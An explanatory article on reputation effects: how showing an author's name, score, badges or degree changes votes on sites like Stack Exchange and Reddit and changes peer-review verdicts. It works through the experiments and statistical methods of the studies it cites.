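# How an author's reputation changes the rating of their work, and whether platforms should hide names

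## What is a reputation signal, and when does it bias a judgment?

A reputation signal is information, shown with a text, about how readers received the author's earlier work. On websites it is usually points, badges or a rank. Reviewers of scientific papers who know the field get much the same information from an author's name and university. People often rate an identical text differently once they know who wrote it. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to find out how large the difference is and whether it is a mistake.

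On English Stack Exchange, for example, where volunteers answer questions about the English language, each answer shows its upvotes minus its downvotes at the top left. The author's name, reputation score, and counts of gold, silver and bronze badges appear at the bottom right. Answers to the same question are listed together, by default with the highest-voted first. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) annotated a page of this kind and marked three things that might sway a voter: the vote total, the answer's position and the author's reputation. The vote total and position concern the post. Voters who follow the existing votes are herding, which is different from being influenced by the author's reputation.

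An identity cue is anything shown alongside a text that lets the reader know who wrote it, such as a name, a score, a badge, an employer or an "AI-written" label. Reputation here means a record or score that sums up how readers received an author's past work. Status is broader. It means an author's standing in other people's eyes, which can come from any source, including a prize, a job or fame.

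A person's reputation can come from their office or their past work, without a numerical score. *Who Is Authoritative?* (Paul, Hong and Chi, 2012) reports interviews with ten active users of the question-and-answer site Quora, which at the time enforced real names and had no points system. One user recalled finding that the mayor had answered a question about why Palo Alto's city hall was so big. The mayor's authority came from holding office rather than from votes on Quora. The users interviewed also looked through people's past answers before deciding whom to follow.

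Scientific journals and conferences have rules about whose identity is visible during review. Under single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors do not see the reviewers'. Under double-blind review, neither side sees the other's names.

### How votes become reputation

Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, is the largest in the Stack Exchange network. Its *What is reputation?*, a help page for the private version of the software, lists 10 reputation points for each upvote on a question or answer, 15 for an answer that the asker accepts, and a loss of 2 for each downvote. Everyone starts with 1 point and cannot fall below it, and users can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits combined. The company calls the total "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you".

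The measurement is rough partly because an upvote counts for five times as much as a downvote. An answer with three upvotes and ten downvotes shows a score of −7, yet its author gains 10 points. Volume also counts, so a hundred answers with one upvote each earn as much as ten answers with ten each. Badges are similar. Stack Overflow (2021) described 95 kinds, most of which users earn by reaching numerical targets. A high score therefore indicates a mixture of skill, persistence and time on the site, and readers can't see the proportions.

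For newcomers, a single vote matters a good deal. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) sampled people who had just posted a question on the public Stack Overflow in 2022. The median user had 15 points, so one upvote raised that person's reputation by 67%.

Reputation points can unlock privileges on a platform. Stack Overflow long required 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote one down, though it has since introduced "free votes" for users below those thresholds (Stack Overflow, 2025). At 2,000 points, users can edit anyone's question or answer without review, according to a Stack Exchange help page, and an older Stack Exchange table lists moderator tools at 10,000. Reddit has long used karma, its equivalent of points, to restrict new accounts. According to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026), the company now wants to rely on karma less because it keeps out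 genuine newcomers along with spammers. Designers have disagreed for years about how prominent reputation should be. Paul and colleagues describe one camp that would play it down to draw contributions from more people, and another that would display it openly so that the community can find and promote good work.

Votes also affect how many people see a post. Stack Overflow ranks posts partly by votes, and posts near the top get more readers, who may add votes of their own.

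### Better work or a better-known name?

The question of how an author's name affects judgments of their work goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science*. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have.

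It is hard to tell whether works by known and unknown authors are comparable. Known authors may score higher because they write better work, which is selection, or because readers see who they are, which is the reputation effect. The reputation effect is the change in a text's evaluation that comes from showing the author's reputation or status while the text stays the same. Dev and colleagues list studies of MySpace, Reddit and YouTube in which people with past success did better in the present, which both explanations predict.

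An invented case shows why we cannot use such a correlation to choose between them. Vera has 40,000 points on a site and Tom has 15. Each posts one answer, and Vera's ends with a score of 12 and Tom's with 6. Nobody knows what score each answer would have received under the other person's name. The three columns on the right show these missing scores under three different assumptions.

| Text and name | Score on the site | If only the text matters | If only the name matters | If both matter |
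|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's text, Vera's name | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Vera's text, Tom's name | unknown | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Tom's text, Vera's name | unknown | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Tom's text, Tom's name | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three columns fit the site's data perfectly. More data of the same kind would not help, since another thousand answers from each author would add to the top and bottom rows and leave the middle two empty. In the last column the gap of 6 splits into two parts:

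12 − 6 = (12 − 10) + (10 − 6)

The first bracket is the difference in ratings when the same text appears under two names, which gives a reputation effect of 2. The second is the selection effect, the difference between two texts under one name, and it equals 4. The site observes only the total difference of 6, so it can't separate the two effects.

An identical-content test is designed to collect the missing rows. The experimenter randomly assigns readers to see the same text under either Vera's name or Tom's. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must then come from the name. Each reader should see only one version, because anyone who saw both would notice that the texts were the same.

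Historical cases allow a rougher version of the test. Merton proposed taking discoveries that two scientists of unequal rank had made independently, then searching citation indexes to see whether other scientists cited the higher-ranking one sooner and more widely. But the two scientists' reports would still be different texts. Merton himself thought that leading scientists tended to emphasize their central findings and play down the peripheral ones, so the famous author's paper may have been clearer.

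An author's name also affects whether anyone opens the text at all. Merton cites a study by the American Psychological Association in which the identity of the authors guided between 15 and 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. An experiment that gives every participant the same page to read measures the name's effect on their judgment but misses its effect on the size of the audience.

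An outsider can hardly run the test on a live platform. Wachs and colleagues did randomise votes on Stack Overflow, in an experiment with 22,856 users, but anyone with suitable accounts can cast a vote, whereas changing the name on someone else's post requires control of the site. Dev and colleagues therefore used voting records from three Stack Exchange sites and a statistical method called instrumental variables. It relies on finding something that raises an author's reputation but affects the votes on the answer in question only through that reputation.

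They estimate that the ordinary correlation understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. If talent were the only complication, the correlation should have overstated the effect, because able authors would collect both badges and votes. Something else may have lowered the correlation. For instance, people with many badges might spend their time on questions that few others read. Or the instruments may have introduced an error. A valid instrument has to meet three conditions, and the data can confirm only one. The other two rest on argument, which is a reason to give more weight to experiments that hold the text fixed.

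### Three meanings of "bias"

Suppose a well-run test finds that Vera's name adds two votes to any text. Whether this is a bias depends on what we compare the rating with.

One possible standard is the rating the text alone deserves. A platform can approximate this by asking similar readers to rate the text without any cues to the author's identity. By this standard, any influence of the name is an error, even if showing names raises every author's ratings by the same amount.

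A different standard is the best estimate a reader could form from all the available information, including the author's name. By this standard, a rating is biased if it is systematically higher or lower than that estimate, so ignoring a useful cue is as much an error as relying on it too heavily.

Another standard is equal treatment of authors, meaning that equal work should get equal marks. Dev and colleagues use this standard to define reputation bias. In their thought experiment, two users with different reputations create "identical" content, and the one with the higher reputation receives more upvotes.

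The best-estimate and equal-treatment standards can give opposite verdicts on the same reader. Suppose a reader needs a fix for a database fault and cannot test it before relying on it. Vera's past answers on such faults worked 90% of the time, and Tom's worked 60% of the time. Both have now posted the same correct answer, word for word, but the reader sees only one of the two posts, and the wording gives no further clue to whether the answer works. A sensible reader will put the chance that it works at 90% under Vera's name and 60% under Tom's. A reader's expectation of a text before reading it is called a prior, and here the reader's estimate depends entirely on it.

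Those figures will be right on average over many such answers, so the reader is unbiased by the best-estimate standard but biased by the equal-treatment standard, because the same answer gets ratings 30 points apart. Tom has a fair complaint because his answer was correct, even though 60% is accurate for his answers as a group. If the site removes the names, and half of its answers come from authors like Vera and half from authors like Tom, the best estimate becomes 75% for both. This treats the two alike, but it rates Vera's answers too low as a group and Tom's too high.

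This doesn't show that deference to known authors is usually sensible. A star-struck reader who gives Vera 99% and Tom 20% fails by all three standards. But we can't distinguish this reader from a sensible one with an identical-content test alone, because both give Vera the higher mark. We also need to find out separately how good the answers were.

According to Merton, readers expect that a new paper by Fermi or Pauling is probably important because each has made important contributions fairly consistently. They therefore read it with special care, which helps them get more out of it. But Merton objected when such deference turned into "an idol of authority", which violated what he called universalism, the norm that a scientific claim should be accepted or rejected regardless of who makes it.

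Merton's example was the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science received one of his manuscripts without his name on it and rejected it as the work of a "paradoxer", roughly a crank. The committee found merit in the paper after learning who had written it. The same paper by an unknown author would presumably have stayed rejected, so the committee's treatment was unequal. Yet its second verdict may well have been more accurate, since Rayleigh's record was good evidence that the paper deserved another look. The first verdict also depended on more than the text, because the committee had guessed what sort of person would write such a paper. This is a single anecdote, and Merton admitted that next to nothing was known about how often editors and referees behaved this way.

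*The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) starts from the puzzle that scientists, including the eminent ones who benefit from the effect, regard it as a misallocation of credit but continue to give credit that way. They may be applying equal treatment when they think about who deserves credit, and the best-estimate standard when they have many papers to get through.

The right standard depends on what the rating is for. Someone who needs working code wants the best estimate of an answer's quality, while Tom, who wants the points for a correct answer, is asking for equal treatment. On Stack Overflow, Wachs and colleagues point out, the same vote ranks the post and adds to its author's reputation. A voter who relies on the author's name to guide readers to a reliable answer therefore also leaves the newcomer with fewer points.

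## How much do votes change when readers can see who wrote a post?

The most direct evidence comes from an 89-week experiment on a live website similar to Reddit, where people share links and vote on each other's comments (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023, *Identity effects in social media*). The experiment randomly showed or hid the commenter's name for each viewer and each comment, so the same comment could appear with a clickable username above it to one viewer and without a name to another. It covered over 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 commenters, according to MIT Sloan (2022), the business school where some of the researchers worked.

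In *New Working Paper*, Taylor described an earlier version of the analysis, in which each comment's author was hidden from a random 5% of viewers. Almost everyone therefore used the site as usual, and the votes were ones people would have cast anyway.

On average, showing the author's name raised the chance of an upvote by about 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.37), or about two extra upvotes per thousand comment views. The reply rate rose by 0.07 points. The downvote rate rose by 0.05 points, which could be due to chance.

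These figures come from a regression table that *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024) reprinted in its reanalysis of the data. The table has no units, but they are almost certainly percentage points. The outcome is whether a viewer upvoted a comment, and one coefficient is above 3, which is too large for a change in probability on a scale from 0 to 1.

The small average combines effects in opposite directions. According to MIT Sloan, commenters with good reputations got more upvotes and replies when their names were shown, while those with poor reputations got fewer of both and more downvotes.

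Names also affected who voted. Suppose ten readers like a comment just as much whether or not they know who wrote it. If three of them upvote it when the name is hidden and five do when they recognise a friend, the score rises by two although nobody has changed their mind. Taylor reported that names on the site changed both who voted and what people thought of the comments.

### Reputation, volume and returned favours

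Taylor's team looked at three things a viewer might know about a commenter. One was reputation, which they measured by past upvotes. Another was production, meaning how much the person had posted. The last was reciprocity, or whether the commenter had upvoted the viewer's own contributions. For reputation, a simplified version of their model is:

chance of a vote = β × reputation + δ × name shown + γ × (reputation × name shown) + viewer + commenter + error

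"Name shown" is 1 if the viewer sees the name and 0 otherwise. Each extra unit of reputation changes the chance of a vote by β when the name is hidden and by β + γ when it is shown, so γ is the part that depends on seeing the name. The viewer term accounts for people who vote on nearly everything, and the commenter term for people whose comments are always popular. The reciprocity model replaces these two terms with one for each pair of viewer and commenter.

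The table gives the original estimates in percentage points. The last column is the published percentage, which the next part explains.

| Trait and type of vote | Slope with names hidden (β) | Change when names are shown (γ) | Slope with names shown (β + γ) | Published percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, upvotes | 0.424 | +0.163 | 0.587 | 28% |
| Reputation, downvotes | −0.129 | −0.199 | −0.328 | 61% |
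| Production, upvotes | −0.207 | +0.127 | −0.080 | 38% |
| Production, downvotes | 0.060 | +0.064 | 0.124 | 52% |
| Reciprocity, upvotes | 3.055 | +2.495 | 5.550 | 45% |
| Reciprocity, downvotes | −0.934 | −1.183 | −2.117 | 56% |

Comments from people with higher reputations got more upvotes, and most of that link remained when viewers couldn't see the name. Better writing could account for the part that remained. The name mattered more for downvotes, since the link between a good reputation and fewer downvotes was two and a half times as steep when viewers could see the name.

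In the results for production, each comment tended to earn slightly fewer upvotes as people posted more, even with names shown, because a familiar name made up for only a little over half of the drop. MIT Sloan summarised the results by saying that viewers are more likely to upvote people who have posted a lot. That is true of the name's effect, since γ is positive, but not of the overall slope.

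Even when names were hidden, viewers were more likely to upvote commenters who had upvoted them, perhaps because the two had been active in the same discussions that week. Showing the name nearly doubled the slope of this relationship. Viewers can knowingly return a favour only if they know who wrote the comment, and this part of the name's effect may have little to do with how good anyone thinks the comment is. The coefficients for reciprocity are much larger than those for reputation, but this doesn't prove that favours matter more, because one unit of reciprocity may not be comparable to one unit of reputation.

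Viewers also voted faster when they could see a name. Taylor and colleagues took this as consistent with a mental shortcut, in which people judge a comment by its author instead of thinking it through. Faster votes aren't necessarily worse, since someone who recognises a reliable commenter may have good reason to spend less time on the comment.

The experiment may understate the influence of names in two ways. Regular readers can sometimes guess the author from the style or from the conversation around a comment. And if the viewers who saw no name could still see a comment's vote total, or saw comments in an order that depended on votes, they were responding to the votes of the majority who did see names. Some of the influence of reputation would then be included in β and mistaken for quality.

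### What "28% to 61% of the variation" means

The range of 28% to 61% that Taylor and colleagues reported applies only to differences in voting "associated with commenters' production, reputation and reciprocity". In its announcement, MIT Sloan left out this qualification and said that the presence or absence of identity cues explained over half of the variance in people's decisions to vote up or down.

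The percentage is a ratio of two coefficients. For reputation and upvotes it is:

γ ÷ (γ + β) = 0.163 ÷ (0.163 + 0.424) = 0.163 ÷ 0.587 = 28%

So 28% of the slope between reputation and upvotes depends on viewers seeing the name. The calculation is similar to the one for Vera and Tom, where the name accounted for 2 votes of the 6-vote gap and the text for the other 4. The 28% doesn't measure how much of all voting depends on names.

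A different statistic, R², measures the share of all the variation in votes that a model accounts for. The model for production and reputation has an R² of 0.068 for upvotes and 0.042 for downvotes. For reciprocity the figures are 0.121 and 0.090. The full model includes more than the name and still explains at most an eighth of the variance in votes, so the name alone cannot explain over half. A low R² doesn't make the effect of the name less real, and it is normal when the outcome is a yes or a no and depends mostly on a reader's mood, interests and attention.

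The ratio has another weakness when β and γ have opposite signs, as they do for production and upvotes. The published 38% ignores the minus sign and is calculated as 0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.207). Showing the name changed the slope from −0.207 to −0.080, which cancelled 61% of the drop, but neither percentage is a share of a whole.

The commenter term removes lasting differences in popularity between people, so β mostly compares a commenter with the same commenter at another time. If some people write better comments year after year, the denominator of the 28% excludes that advantage. The name's share of the whole gap between a celebrated commenter and an unknown one could therefore be well below 28%.

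Chand and colleagues obtained the original data and ran the original code. Their results differed slightly because the software discarded fewer incomplete records, leaving 12,584,849 observations instead of 12,583,408. The percentage for reputation and upvotes fell from 28% to 26%.

The reanalysis gives a range of 26% to 60% for votes, which is hardly different from what Taylor and colleagues published. Its abstract gives the range for voting as 15% to 60%, which seems to cut the lower end almost in half, but the 15% is for replies, where γ is 0.006 and not distinguishable from zero. The same figure in the original analysis was 25%, which the original headline left out because it covered only votes.

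Chand and colleagues then tried a mixed-effects model, which treats each commenter's general popularity and each viewer's general readiness to vote as random draws from a distribution. The original model removed them person by person. The estimates barely changed, but the confidence intervals became much narrower. The interval for the average effect of showing a name on upvotes went from 0.024–0.376 to 0.151–0.249. This extra precision deserves little weight, because a standard model of this kind assumes that a commenter's general popularity is unrelated to their reputation, which is hard to believe on a site where reputation consists of past upvotes.

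They also objected that the original paper counted results as significant at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The result in the row for production and downvotes is significant only at the looser threshold. The reanalysis reproduced the published numbers from the data, and the findings held under one other model. It used no new data, though, so the findings still come from a single site.

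### Luck as a substitute for an experiment

Dev and colleagues analyzed about 1.9 million answers from a September 2017 copy of three Stack Exchange sites: English, Math and Superuser, which is for computer users. To separate reputation from ability, they used instrumental variables that in effect measure luck.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able, and each answered one question last year. Ana's question drew 50,000 readers and Ben's drew 500, so her answer got more votes, and therefore more points and badges, although it was no better. If her next answer, to an ordinary question, also gets more votes than Ben's, her reputation is the likely reason.

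Dev and colleagues used this luck as their instrument. They measured it in five ways: the total views, favourites, votes, comments and answers on all the questions a person had answered before. Their first regression predicts a person's badges from these totals. The second relates the votes on the current answer to the predicted badges, so it uses only the variation in badges that the totals predict. They also controlled for the popularity of the current question, in case some people always answer popular ones.

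On Math, with all five instruments and the controls, the coefficient for gold badges rose from 0.113 in an ordinary regression to 0.179. The effect of gold badges was about twice as large on English, where the quality of an answer is more a matter of taste. Across the sites, ordinary regression understated the effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. For the reputation score, the two methods gave nearly the same small estimate.

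This method assumes that the popularity of the questions someone answered earlier affects votes on their current answer only through reputation, and there are reasons to doubt that. Dev and colleagues rejected the number of answers a person had written as an instrument, because practice might make their later answers better. But the five instruments they kept are totals that grow with every question a person answers, so they can reflect practice too. A good answer may also draw readers to a question from search engines, so the question's popularity may partly reflect the author's skill.

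Comparing the estimates from the five instruments is a partial check. If all five were valid and a badge had the same effect on everyone's votes, the estimates should be roughly equal. On Math, without controls, they range from 0.153 to 0.234, with margins of error of about 0.002, so either some of the instruments are invalid or the effect differs between groups of authors.

It is also doubtful that badges matter more to voters than points do, as Dev and colleagues concluded. They tested each signal in a separate model. With a single instrument, the estimate is a fraction:

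effect of the signal = (how much votes rise with past popularity) ÷ (how much the signal rises with past popularity)

The numerator of the fraction is the same whether the signal is gold badges or points. Gold badges are rare and accumulate slowly, so their denominator is smaller and the resulting estimate is larger. With views as the instrument on Math, the estimate is 0.234 for gold badges and 0.055 for the reputation score. These two estimates could occur even if voters ignored badges and looked only at points.

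This may also be why the ordinary regression seemed to understate the effect of gold badges but not of points. The number of gold badges is a crude measure of an author's overall standing, and ordinary regressions tend to underestimate the effect of something measured crudely. An author's visible record as a whole probably raises votes, but how much of that effect comes from the badges is uncertain.

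### Verified degrees on Reddit

Status can also come from outside a site. On r/Science, a Reddit community for sharing peer-reviewed research, members can send the moderators proof of a degree and display the degree beside their name in a tag called a flair, such as "PhD | Psychology". In *Trust me, I have a Ph.D*, Park, Kwak and colleagues (2020) compared posts with and without these tags from 2014 to 2017 on r/Science and on r/EverythingScience, which accepts more casual material.

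Park and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each post was to carry a degree tag, given its topic, the wording of its title and its author's karma. They then compared each tagged post with five untagged posts that had similar estimated likelihoods. This method is meant to imitate an experiment by comparing posts that differ, as far as possible, only in the tag.

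In r/Science, posts with a doctoral tag scored 188 points more than matched untagged posts, with a standard error of 43, and drew about 42 more comments. The score difference was roughly a third as large for master's and graduate-student tags, and those estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. For bachelor's degrees, the researchers could not find a comparable set of untagged posts. In r/EverythingScience, posts with a doctoral tag scored about 14 points more, and tags for lower degrees had no clear effect.

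An advantage of 188 points is larger than the average score of a post in r/Science, which was 144. But the median score was 1. A few very popular posts pull up the average, and the tag cannot have added 188 points to a typical post. For example, raising the chance of a 20,000-point hit by one percentage point would add 200 points to the average and leave nearly all other scores unchanged.

The matching also doesn't account for the quality of the linked paper. Posts in r/Science link to other people's papers, but the measures of quality all describe the post's title. Someone with a doctorate may choose more important papers to share, so two posts with similar titles could still link to papers of different importance. Park and colleagues warned that they could not rule out unmeasured differences of this sort. When they left the post authors' reputations out of the matching, the estimated effect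 of a master's degree changed direction, so another missing variable might matter as much.

The tag may also change the posts themselves. In a small sample of 50 members with various degrees, those with doctorates wrote longer titles after they began displaying their degrees. A test using identical posts would rule this out.

Readers also have to know what a cue means. In the second experiment in *Virtual lab coats*, a badge confirming the author's identity made no clear difference to how credible participants found the source of a social media post. The estimated difference was −0.06 (95% interval −0.58 to 0.45), but it was 1.36 when participants saw the posts again after learning what the badges stood for. A "PhD" tag needs no such explanation, and regulars on a discussion site already know many of the names.

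### Newer experiments

Some recent studies have varied something other than whether readers can see the author's name. For example, Wachs and colleagues randomised upvotes on Stack Overflow. Upvotes also make a post more visible, so the experiment can't isolate how readers respond to a better-known name.

In June 2024, X, formerly Twitter, hid the names of people who liked a post. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports no detectable platform-wide rise in likes for posts that people might be embarrassed to endorse, such as political ones. In a survey experiment, however, some participants said they would be more willing to like such posts in private. Authors' names stayed visible throughout, so the result tells us little about hiding them. But the mismatch between the survey answers and behaviour on the site suggests caution about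 asking people how they would vote if names were hidden.

A trial registration called *Mitigating Gender Bias* describes how people who don't control a site can vary the author of a post, by posting mathematics questions and answers from their own accounts, some new and some with an established reputation.

### How many votes is a name worth?

The experiment on the Reddit-like site recorded about 12.6 million observations, each pairing one viewer with one comment. Spread over nearly 350,000 comments, that is about 36 viewers per comment. If showing the name adds 0.196 percentage points to the chance of an upvote, the average comment gains:

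36 × 0.00196 ≈ 0.07 upvotes

That is one extra upvote for every 14 comments. Whether this is a lot depends on how often people vote. If viewers upvote one comment in 50, showing the name increases upvotes by about 10%, but if they upvote one in five, the increase is 1%.

A better reputation adds to this effect. For each extra unit on the study's reputation scale, seeing the author's name raises the share of viewers who upvote a comment by another 0.163 percentage points and lowers the share who downvote it by 0.199 points. Together, these changes raise the comment's net score by 3.6 votes per thousand viewers, or about an eighth of a vote for a comment with 36 viewers.

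On Stack Exchange, the coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so the effect grows with the score an answer would have had anyway. Take an answer on Math that would score 5 if its author had no gold badges. With the coefficient of 0.179, one gold badge raises it to:

(5 + 1) × 2^0.179 − 1 ≈ 5.8

Nine gold badges raise it to about 8. The coefficient from the ordinary regression gives about 5.5 and 6.8 instead. These are rough estimates of the effect of an established reputation, because there are doubts about the instruments and gold badges probably stand in for the author's whole record.

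In all three studies, work usually got more votes than comparable work when readers could see that its author had a good reputation or an advanced degree. The evidence is strongest on the Reddit-like site, where the text was identical. The results can't be combined into a single number because one study measures the effect per viewer, another finds an effect that depends on the score an answer already has, and the third reports an average dominated by a few huge successes. The effect also varies by community. Gold badges brought more votes on English than on Math, and a doctorate brought more in r/Science than in r/EverythingScience.

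A well-known name probably adds between a fraction of a vote and a few votes to most posts. The gain grows with the audience. At two extra upvotes per thousand viewers, a comment that 50,000 people see would gain about 100. Where a site sorts answers by score, even one vote can change which of two equally good answers appears first.

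## How much do expert reviewers' verdicts change with the author's name?

In experiments with very famous names, the author's name has changed scientific journal reviewers' verdicts a great deal. Studies of ordinary submissions mostly find small effects, and some find none. One might expect the name to matter less to reviewers than to people voting on a website, who may give a comment a few seconds, because reviewers know the subject, usually spend hours on a paper and have to give reasons for their verdict.

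### A Nobel laureate and a junior researcher

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their employer's prestige could not explain any difference in reviewers' verdicts. They had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't find its authors by searching for the title.

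The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Each saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name, depending on their group. The journal described the named author as the corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal, which left open whether the paper had other authors. Of those invited, 534 sent in a report.

| Name in the invitation | Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
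|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 30% | 36% | 15% |

The top three rows give the cleanest comparison because everyone in them received the same anonymous invitation. Reviewers saw an author's name, if at all, only when they opened the paper, after agreeing to review it. If the invitation had named Smith, his admirers might have been more likely to accept, and that could have led to the better verdicts. The researchers assigned people to groups once, before sending any invitations, and kept everyone at the same university in the same group so that colleagues would not compare notes.

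Among these reviewers, 65% recommended rejecting the paper when it carried Inoua's name, and 23% when it carried Smith's. The difference is 43 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 31 to 55. The rejection rate for the anonymous version fell in between, so Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it.

Reviewers advise the editor, who makes the decision. Suppose two reviewers judge a paper independently, and the editor rejects it if either recommends rejection. At the rates in the table, the paper would survive the first round 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. Papers that survive are sent back for revision, and this journal went on to publish 93% of those it sent back between 2018 and 2020.

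Reviewers also rated six statements about the paper, including that the data supported its conclusions and that its figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, although the data and figures were the same. Inoua's name clearly lowered them on three.

### When the invitation names the author

Smith's name also made reviewers easier to find. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named him, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The last two figures are too close to establish a difference, so an ordinary author's name may matter little at this stage. When the Finnish Medical Journal stopped showing authors' names in 2017, the share of invitations that led to a review went from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*.

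Among reviewers who knew the paper was by Inoua when they agreed to review it, 52% advised rejection, compared with 65% of those who learned his name later. The 52% is close to the 48% for the anonymous version, and the difference could easily be chance. Naming authors in invitations may therefore do little harm to an unknown author, because harsher reviewers are more likely to decline, but the study had too few reviewers to detect a small penalty. Smith still had a large advantage over anonymous review, with 19% advising rejection against 48%.

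### What one paper can show

With about a hundred reports in each group, the gap between Smith and Inoua is hard to explain by chance. All the reports concern one paper, though. Another 500 would make the estimate for that paper more precise, but we still wouldn't know how large the gap is for other papers.

The author's name may have affected verdicts on this paper unusually strongly, because reviewers who saw no name disagreed about it. Nearly half of them advised rejection, compared with the journal's usual 36%, while about a quarter wanted only minor changes or none. A name can more easily change the verdict on a paper like this than on one that nearly everyone would accept or reject.

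The two authors are also near opposite extremes of fame in their profession. Huber and colleagues point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so racial discrimination, rather than fame, could account for part of the gap. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in research on peer review, but not that it concerned names.

An earlier experiment in surgery suggests that the result extends beyond finance. Okike and colleagues (2016) invented a paper on communication in the operating room and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. An orthopaedics journal sent it to 256 reviewers. Among the 119 who responded, those who could see the names were more favourable. The experiment had no version with little-known authors, so it can't show whether reviewers rate their work lower than anonymous work.

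### Earlier trials

The best-known early experiment had no comparison group. In 1982, Peters and Ceci took 12 articles that respected psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and resubmitted the articles to the same journals. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

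This looks like strong evidence that the original names had helped, although some of the articles might have been rejected on resubmission under any name. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites a test in which the machine-learning conference NIPS put some papers through two parallel reviews. The test suggested that repeating the process would accept only 38% to 64% of the same papers. At that rate, three to six of the nine psychology articles would have been rejected on resubmission even under their original names. Eight were rejected, but nine articles are too few to settle the matter, and psychology journals may be less consistent than NIPS. Peters and Ceci also changed names and institutions together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

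In an experiment published in 1991, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. The two groups contained different papers, but random assignment should make them about equally good on average.

*Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) found that acceptance rates under double-blind review were 7.5% lower for institutions ranked 6 to 20 and 4.9% lower for those ranked 21 to 50, but differed little for the top five or for those ranked below 50. If reviewers simply favoured prestige, hiding names should have lowered the top five's acceptance rate the most. Their papers may have been good enough to get in anyway, or reviewers may have recognised them without the names. The pattern could also be partly noise, since dividing the papers by rank leaves fewer in each group.

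Tomkins and colleagues ran their trial at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Nearly all of the 500 papers had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. The researchers combined the marks from the two who could not into a quality score for each paper. They then tested whether papers by prominent authors did better with the other two reviewers than papers with the same score by less prominent authors.

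The odds of a positive verdict were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier papers at the WSDM conference and 100 publications in all. They were 1.58 times as high for papers with an author at a top university, and 2.10 times as high for papers with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

These figures are odds ratios, although *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* cites them as how many times "more likely" acceptance was. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive verdict has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.63 gives a 35% chance, whereas multiplying the chance itself by 1.63 would give 41%.

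The estimates may include some real differences in quality. The quality score came from only two reviewers, who didn't see the authors' names, and the marks of such pairs had a correlation of just 0.38. If famous authors wrote better papers in ways these two missed, the two reviewers who saw the names might notice those strengths in the text, and the model would count their higher marks as an effect of the name.

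The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for. Those who could see names bid for 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for those who couldn't, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have had different reasons for wanting the same paper. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) refers readers to published concerns about the trial's design and statistics. However, the effect probably looked smaller because the papers themselves carried no names, so reviewers in the single-blind group saw the names only on the conference website.

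### A conference that began hiding names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed reviewers the authors' names in 2017 and hid them from 2018 on. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, collected 5,027 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2020. They ranked each year's papers by how often other researchers had cited the authors' previous work.

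If seeing names led reviewers to favor prestigious authors, hiding the names should have weakened the link between prestige and scores. In 2017, when reviewers could see names, papers at the top of the prestige ranking scored 0.92 points higher than those at the bottom, on a scale from 1 to 10. Under double-blind review, the gap was 0.82 points. The change of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.23, so the data are consistent with both no change and a drop of half a point.

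Sun and colleagues then divided the papers into thirds by prestige. Scores in the top third fell clearly between 2017 and 2018, while the changes in the other two thirds were not statistically significant. They concluded that hiding names had removed an advantage for the best-known authors. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the two falls differ. In their regression, scores dropped by about 0.30 points at the top of the ranking and 0.20 at the bottom, so reviewers may just have marked all papers harder in 2018. Shah mentions another analysis of the same change, by Manzoor and Shah (2021), which did find that visible names had favoured authors from top-ranked institutions.

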